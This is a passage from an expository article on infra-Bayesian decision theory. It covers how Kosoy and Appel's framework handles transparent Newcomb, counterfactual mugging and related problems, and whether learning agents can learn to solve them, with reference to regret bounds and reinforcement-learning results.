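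The more accurate Omega is, the more episodes it takes to reduce the worst-case loss. If Omega errs only once in 10,000 times, it takes about 100,000 episodes, instead of 1,000, to bring that loss down to 0.037. Kosoy's phrase "very large class" is therefore accurate in the limit, since any error rate above zero is enough. But an agent that plays a limited number of rounds against an almost perfect Omega has little more information than one that faces a perfect Omega.

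The noise can also come from the agent. Kosoy suggested on AXRP that the agent might occasionally do the opposite of what it intends, as learning algorithms often do to explore. The host, Daniel Filan, doubted that this would help. If Omega expects the agent to two-box and leaves the box empty, a random change in what the agent would do with a full box is still never observed.

Kosoy's answer was that the box has to respond to the coin as well. In the agent's model of the game, Omega predicts the intended action, a biased coin then decides whether to reverse it, and Omega fills the box according to the result. Suppose the agent intends to one-box, but Omega predicts that it intends to two-box. If the coin reverses the action, Omega expects one-boxing and fills the box. The agent then sees a full box and still intends to one-box, which contradicts the prediction. The agent incurs a small penalty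 for its random actions. Kosoy called the approach "a little hacky" and knew of no deep justification for it. It also doesn't help against an Omega that responds only to the agent's intentions.

### Keeping Omega perfect

Appel and Kosoy's 2020 theory had two ways to get the right answer without noise. One was to allow "acausal" hypotheses, which list the possible outcomes for each policy directly and don't have to come from a set of ordinary environments. In the acausal hypothesis for transparent Newcomb, either policy that one-boxes on seeing a full box leads to a full box and $1 million. Murphy can't choose a false prediction, so the agent chooses correctly.

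The other way keeps the environments but allows infinitesimal probabilities. Suppose Omega's error rate shrinks towards zero while it falsely predicts two-boxing. As long as the rate is positive, the agent has some chance of reaching Nirvana, so its expected reward is infinite. At exactly zero, the expected reward drops to the contents of the clear box. Appel and Kosoy prevented the drop with "surmeasures", which record whether each route to Nirvana is possible as well as how probable it is. A possible route with probability zero counts as having an infinitesimal probability, so Murphy still avoids it. This works only if Nirvana is infinitely rewarding. In the 2025 version, deleting an infinitesimal amount of probability would reduce the agent's loss only infinitesimally, which wouldn't deter Murphy.

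The two approaches are equivalent. Appel and Kosoy proved that adding Nirvana to an acausal hypothesis in this way turns it into a hypothesis about environments with infinitesimal probabilities, and that removing Nirvana recovers the original.

The method also relies on acausal hypotheses to agree with UDT on single problems in which choices in the distant future have little effect on the present. This agreement is part of Appel and Kosoy's Theorem 6, which covers perfect transparent Newcomb. The theorem extends to sets of such problems, as long as the influence of future choices fades at a rate that holds for the entire set. The agent then picks the policy with the best worst case over the set.

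The theorem assumes that the hypothesis already specifies the correct consequences of every policy. It shows that worst-case reasoning can reproduce UDT's choices, but not how an agent would arrive at such a hypothesis.

### Is it fair to exclude these problems?

In 2023, a researcher who had spent three months studying infra-Bayesianism under Kosoy published a mostly critical review of it, but praised its handling of Newcomb-like problems. The researcher considered the transparent version of Newcomb's problem a fairly minor difficulty that a little randomness could fix.

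One commenter thought the failure on transparent boxes was far more serious, because it shows that the Nirvana trick only returns what its designers put in. The commenter also asked whether a newer version without Nirvana would have the same problem. It does, since the losses in the table of four policies come from deleting probability, not from Nirvana. The table also counts against the idea that the designers simply put in the answer, because the same rule gives the right choice in the empty-box version and the wrong one here.

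Kosoy replied that perhaps agents shouldn't be expected to succeed in such cases. Decision theorists generally accept that some problems are unfair, because someone can always design a game that rewards one peculiar kind of agent. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who developed timeless decision theory, a forerunner of UDT, gave the example of an agent that chooses options by alphabetical order. Other agents aren't irrational just because some games would favour this one. Kosoy proposed that a fair environment must, among other things, be pseudocausal, meaning that it may not punish an agent for what the agent would do in situations that have probability zero. On AXRP two years earlier, she had been unsure whether this was a good enough test of fairness.

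UDT tells an agent to stick to its policy even after it observes something that its hypothesis says can never happen. Kosoy argued that this is "too updateless" for a learning agent, which has to treat such an observation as proof that the hypothesis is wrong and act on its other hypotheses instead. The commenter expected more of learning agents. Kosoy answered that there was probably an impossibility theorem, but she did not state one.

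Kosoy's argument applies to an agent that plans to two-box. If that agent sees a full box, it learns that its hypothesis about Omega is false, and it no longer has a reason to leave the $1,000. But an agent that plans to one-box on a full box expects to see a full box, so it can follow its plan without contradicting its beliefs. The argument therefore explains how a learner could fail to discover the better policy. It is less convincing as a reason to call the problem unfair, since an available policy wins the million without requiring the agent to act on a hypothesis it has refuted.

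### Infra-Bayesian physicalism

Kosoy soon corrected part of her reply, after her spouse Marcus pointed out that it misdescribed another branch of the theory, infra-Bayesian physicalism. In Filan's 2022 AXRP episode *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*, she explains that a physicalist agent's hypotheses describe the universe from outside rather than from the agent's own point of view. The agent looks for places in that universe where its own source code is running, and it expects to observe the inputs that the code receives there. *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, by Kosoy and Appel, makes this precise with hypotheses that cover both physical states and the results of computations. It uses a mathematical operation called the bridge transform to determine which computations the universe runs.

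According to Kosoy's correction, a physicalist agent would one-box in a straightforward repeated version of transparent Newcomb, so pseudocausality isn't the right test of fairness for such an agent. The agent still departs from UDT in more complicated problems. In one of her examples, the agent presses button A or button B and then plays Newcomb's problem. Omega fills the opaque box only if the agent would one-box both after pressing A and after pressing B, and the agent isn't allowed to randomize. A UDT agent one-boxes, but a physicalist agent that intends to press A might two-box, because it regards the version of itself that presses B as "not really me" and considers that version's behaviour unpredictable.

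In a later review of *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, Kosoy wrote that the strongest objection to the theory concerns its "monotonicity principle", a constraint on values under which an agent can never prefer that a computation not be run. People seem to have such preferences, for example that a simulation of someone suffering not be run. Every solution she knew of required accepting some strange philosophical conclusion.

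## Can an agent learn to solve Newcombian problems?

In the calculations so far, the agent started with a correct description of its problem. When Appel and Kosoy went through a list of decision problems in 2020, they called this "cheating, in a sense". They were more interested in whether an agent with a broad prior could learn such a problem by facing it repeatedly.

### Regret and learnability

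Infra-Bayesianism measures learning by regret. Let V_Θ(π) be the worst-case expected reward of policy π under hypothesis Θ, averaged over time with discount factor γ. The regret of π on Θ is

R(π, Θ) = [max over π′ of V_Θ(π′)] − V_Θ(π)

Regret compares the agent with one that knew Θ from the start but still had to guard against Murphy. A set of hypotheses is learnable if there is a family of policies, one for each γ, whose regret on every hypothesis in the set goes to zero as γ approaches 1. The same policy has to work for all the hypotheses because the agent doesn't know which one is true. As γ approaches 1, what the agent loses by exploring early becomes a negligible part of the total.

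Some sets of hypotheses are not learnable because they contain traps. Suppose an agent must press one of two buttons, once and for all. One gives a reward of 1 forever and the other gives nothing forever, and two hypotheses disagree about which is which. Whichever button the agent presses, its regret is 1 under one of the hypotheses.

Proposition 12 of *Belief Functions and Decision Theory* shows that if a set of hypotheses is learnable, then policies that are optimal for a prior giving every hypothesis some weight will learn it. The agent's value under the prior is the average of its values under the hypotheses Θ_i, weighted by their prior weights ζ_i, so an optimal policy π also minimizes the average regret, Σ ζ_i R(π, Θ_i). If some family of policies brings the regret on every hypothesis to zero, its average regret goes to zero too, and so does that of the optimal policies, which is no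 larger. Since regret is never negative, their regret on Θ_i is at most their average regret divided by ζ_i. For a hypothesis with weight 1/1,000, it may be a thousand times the average, but it still goes to zero.

The proposition doesn't show that any set of Newcombian problems is learnable. It also doesn't establish how many episodes learning would take or how an agent could compute the optimal policy.

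Low regret also doesn't guarantee a good result in the real problem, because regret is measured against a worst case. With transparent boxes and a perfect Omega, an agent that always two-boxes wins only $1,000 an episode, but it has zero regret on Gelb's supra-POMDP because no policy has a better worst case. The convergence theorem does provide this guarantee for pseudocausal problems, such as the original Newcomb's problem. Gelb concludes in *Formalizing Newcombian problems with fuzzy infra-Bayesianism* that if the right supra-POMDP for that problem is among the agent's hypotheses, the agent must converge to one-boxing to achieve low regret.

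### What ordinary reinforcement learners do

According to Kosoy, an agent doesn't need infra-Bayesianism to solve a repeated Newcomb's problem. Almost any reasonable reinforcement learning algorithm will try both actions, find that one-boxing pays more, and stick to it. But she says such algorithms fail on repeated counterfactual mugging and XOR blackmail. In counterfactual mugging, a learner that pays after heads sees only the cost. The prize comes in other episodes, after tails, where the learner has made no choice that could be credited for it.

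In *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (2021), Bell, Linsefors and colleagues found that value-based learners can fail even on Newcomb's problem. These learners estimate how much reward each action leads to and increasingly choose the action with the highest estimate. The paper studies them in Newcomblike decision processes, where rewards and transitions depend on the current state, the action and the policy, which gives the probability of each action.

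In their version of Newcomb's problem, the agent one-boxes with probability p. The predictor knows p, but not which action the agent will draw, and fills the opaque box with probability p. A full opaque box is worth 10 and the clear box is worth 5, so the expected rewards are:

- 10p for one-boxing
- 10p + 5 for two-boxing
- p × 10p + (1 − p)(10p + 5) = 5 + 5p for the policy as a whole

The best policy is to one-box every time, which earns 10. But for any fixed p, two-boxing earns 5 more than one-boxing. A learner that keeps trying both actions discovers this and two-boxes more often, which lowers p and therefore the reward from both actions. If its policy converges, it ends up two-boxing every time and earning 5.

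A policy is ratifiable if every action it takes has the highest expected reward, given that the agent follows that policy. In this example, only "always two-box" is ratifiable. Bell and colleagues proved that if a value-based learner's estimates become accurate and it eventually chooses the action with the highest estimate, it can converge only to a ratifiable policy. In some problems it can't converge at all. A learner that stops exploring has to meet a weaker condition, that the actions it still takes are equally good. "Always one-box" meets this condition because it takes only one action. The learner could settle on this policy, which is the best one, but only if it stops checking the reward for two-boxing.

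Kosoy reaches a different conclusion from Bell and colleagues because their predictors predict different things. If Omega predicts the action, a one-boxer finds the box full and a two-boxer finds it empty, so one-boxing has the better results in the learner's records. Bell and colleagues note that this version is an ordinary decision process. If Omega predicts only p, the action the agent happens to draw is unrelated to what is in the box.

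Kosoy had discussed this second version in her comments on *Formalising decision theory is hard*. She thought an agent would struggle to learn from experience how the predictor responds to probabilities. An "incomplete model", a forerunner of the infra-Bayesian hypothesis, could probably describe the predictor, but the model would be complex and hard to learn.

One solution is to make the choice of p the action and have a random device in the environment use p to make the random choice. Each value of p then has its own expected reward, 5 + 5p, and a learner that compares these rewards will settle on p = 1.

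### An infra-Bayesian agent in code

Gelb considers it an advantage of IBDT over functional decision theory, a close relative of UDT, that a learning agent can run IBDT as code. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues built such an agent in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026), for problems with a single state and finitely many outcomes. The agent stores a hypothesis as a finite list of the pairs (m, b) from the 2020 theory, leaving out pairs that could never determine the worst case. It compares a grid of policies, including random ones, and picks the one with the best worst case.

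In their version of Newcomb's problem, the transparent box holds $1 and the opaque box holds $10 if the predictor expects one-boxing. The predictor's accuracy α ranges from 0.5 to 1. It reads the agent's probability p of one-boxing and predicts one-boxing with probability

q = p(2α − 1) + (1 − α)

A perfect predictor therefore predicts one-boxing with probability p, and a useless one does so half the time whatever p is. On average the agent gets 10q dollars from the opaque box, plus $1 whenever it two-boxes. Its expected reward is

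10q + (1 − p) = (20α − 11)p + 11 − 10α

If α is above 0.55, this increases with p, so the agent should always one-box. If α is below 0.55, it should always two-box, and at exactly 0.55 every policy earns $5.50. In simulations averaged over 1,000 episodes, the agent consistently chose the best policy.

This isn't evidence that the agent can learn to solve Newcomb's problem, because Aryal and colleagues gave it the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so there was, as they write, "nothing to be learned". The experiment checks that the code finds the maximum of the formula above, and any method that optimized over p with the same formula would make the same choices. They say the agent one-boxes "for the correct reason", unlike an EDT agent, but they also say an EDT agent would one-box here, so the agent's behavior can't show which reason it had. The experiment also doesn't test the Nirvana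 trick or the deletion of probability, because the model specifies how the predictor responds to each p, so Murphy can't make false predictions.

The agent did learn in a different experiment, where the environment didn't depend on its policy. It chose between two arms, one giving a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and it didn't know which was which. In "risky" worlds, pulling the better arm also carried some chance of losing 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent used an ordinary prior over which arm was better, but assumed the worst about whether the world was risky.

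| Share of worlds that are risky | Bayesian agent's prior for "risky" | Median regret, Bayesian | Median regret, infra-Bayesian |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 99% | 9.6 | 9.6 |
| 99% | 1% | 609.6 | 9.6 |
| 1% | 1% | 0.4 | 39.6 |

The infra-Bayesian agent did better than the Bayesian agent only when the Bayesian agent's prior was badly wrong. In safe worlds, the infra-Bayesian agent's caution made it do worse. A regret of 39.6 equals the expected loss from pulling the worse arm 99 times.

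Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that their regret bounds are still linear in the number of rounds, so the bounds don't guarantee that the average shortfall per round will shrink with experience.

### How much experience would learning take?

An agent could learn any repeated Newcombian problem with a finite horizon by following each policy for many episodes and then keeping the one with the lowest average loss. This would work even for counterfactual mugging and perfect transparent boxes, as long as Omega responds to the policy the agent is using in the current episode. The difficulty is the number of policies. With two actions, two possible observations and five steps, a policy picks an action for each of the 31 strings of fewer than five observations, so there are 2^31 policies, or more than two billion.

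An agent that understands how the predictor works could need far less data. Suppose the agent in Aryal and colleagues' version of Newcomb's problem knew everything except α. If it one-boxed for a while, it would find the box full in a fraction α of the rounds. It could then work out which of its policies was best without trying the others.

Commenters on Kosoy's AXRP interview discussed whether infra-Bayesianism reduces the amount of data needed in this way. One thought that a theory limited to pseudocausal problems was about the statistics of environments and not their internal workings. The reply was that infra-Bayesian hypotheses reflect the structure of Newcombian problems, so the amount of data needed would "likely scale with their intrinsic complexity", whereas pure trial and error would need much more. The commenter still saw the failure on transparent boxes as a sign that the theory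 is about finding actions that do well across a probability distribution, and not about what logically causes a program to succeed. The response was that there was some truth in this, since an agent's beliefs have to take a form that it can learn.

The example with unknown accuracy supports the reply in one very simple case. Supporting it in general would require a regret bound for a broad class of Newcombian problems. The closest results so far are about robust bandits. In each round of a robust bandit problem, the agent picks an "arm", the hypothesis supplies a set of distributions for that arm, and an adversary picks a distribution from the set. Regret is measured relative to the best worst-case value under the true hypothesis.

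Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, point out that an arm can be a whole policy for an episode. A Newcombian problem ν gives one distribution over outcomes for each policy, so their general framework can express it. Their general regret bound depends on a "decision-estimation coefficient", which measures how much reward an agent may have to give up while it can't tell the remaining hypotheses apart. Getting a useful bound for Newcombian problems would require estimating this coefficient for a class of them.

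Appel and Kosoy provide estimates for two other classes, robust linear bandits and robust Markov decision processes. For the latter, they prove that regret over T episodes grows no faster than H√(S³AT), ignoring logarithmic factors, where H is the number of steps per episode, S the number of states and A the number of actions. The bound on average regret per episode therefore shrinks in proportion to 1/√T. But the hypotheses in these classes are sets of ordinary environments, without Nirvana or deleted probability. Such a hypothesis can allow the box to be full or empty, but can't require it to be full for a one-boxer, so these bounds don't cover Newcombian problems.

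The algorithms behind these bounds may also take too long to run. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) gives a fast algorithm for a special case, where the arms and the outcomes each form a ball and linear equations relate the arm to the average outcome. Its regret grows roughly as √T. The problem becomes NP-hard if the outcomes form a simplex (a triangle, or its equivalent in other dimensions) or if the arms form a general polytope. In these cases, even finding the best arm for a known hypothesis is hard. The paper also gives an example where finding the best arm is easy but learning is hard.

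Kosoy and Pathak mention predictors as a reason to study non-realizable learning, but they don't analyze any policy-dependent class. They do remark that when there are finitely many arms, a standard algorithm called Exp3 has regret of roughly √(KT) for K arms, or √(K/T) per episode. This applies if each whole policy is treated as an arm. With the two billion policies above, guaranteeing an average regret of 0.1 would take more than 200 billion episodes of the trial and error that infra-Bayesian hypotheses were supposed to avoid.

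### Problems that happen only once

Someone asked Kosoy why she focuses on repeated games, when part of the appeal of UDT and similar theories is that they recommend one-boxing even if the game is played only once. She answered that a theory of learning has to give the agent a way to gather evidence, and repetition is the simplest way.

For one-shot games, Kosoy draws on Abram Demski's idea that every game is repeated in "logical time". Before it acts, an agent can work through many similar games in its head. Her framework of "metacognitive agents" separates this kind of learning, which takes only computation, from learning by acting in the world. The amount of computation takes the place of the number of rounds, and she expects her conclusions about repeated games to carry over to one-shot games.

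Kosoy's earlier comments on *Formalising decision theory is hard* include a debate about a predictor with much less computing power than the agent. If the predictor learns from the agent's past choices, the agent can learn that one-boxing now will fill the box later. But if the games are far apart and the agent cares little about the future, it two-boxes. Kosoy accepted this, because such an agent prefers the immediate gain. Her opponent objected that a predictor with access to the agent's source code might predict correctly even in the first game, in which case a predictable one-boxer would do better immediately. Kosoy replied that the agent would still have to learn this about the predictor, perhaps by meeting many predictors in turn. An agent that starts out ignorant must also care about the distant future to have time to learn.

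She then sketched what the agent might learn. Suppose the predictor simulates the agent, and succeeds only if the agent runs no program that is too computationally demanding for the predictor to simulate. The agent could learn that the box will be full if it avoids such programs and one-boxes. This hypothesis leaves open what happens otherwise, so the agent doesn't need a complete model of the predictor.

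It is harder to see what an agent should do when it meets another agent only once and each can read the other's source code. The agent would have to learn what source code means by dealing with many different agents, and then apply this to one it has never met. Kosoy believes a solution exists, but says she has only "vague ideas" about it.
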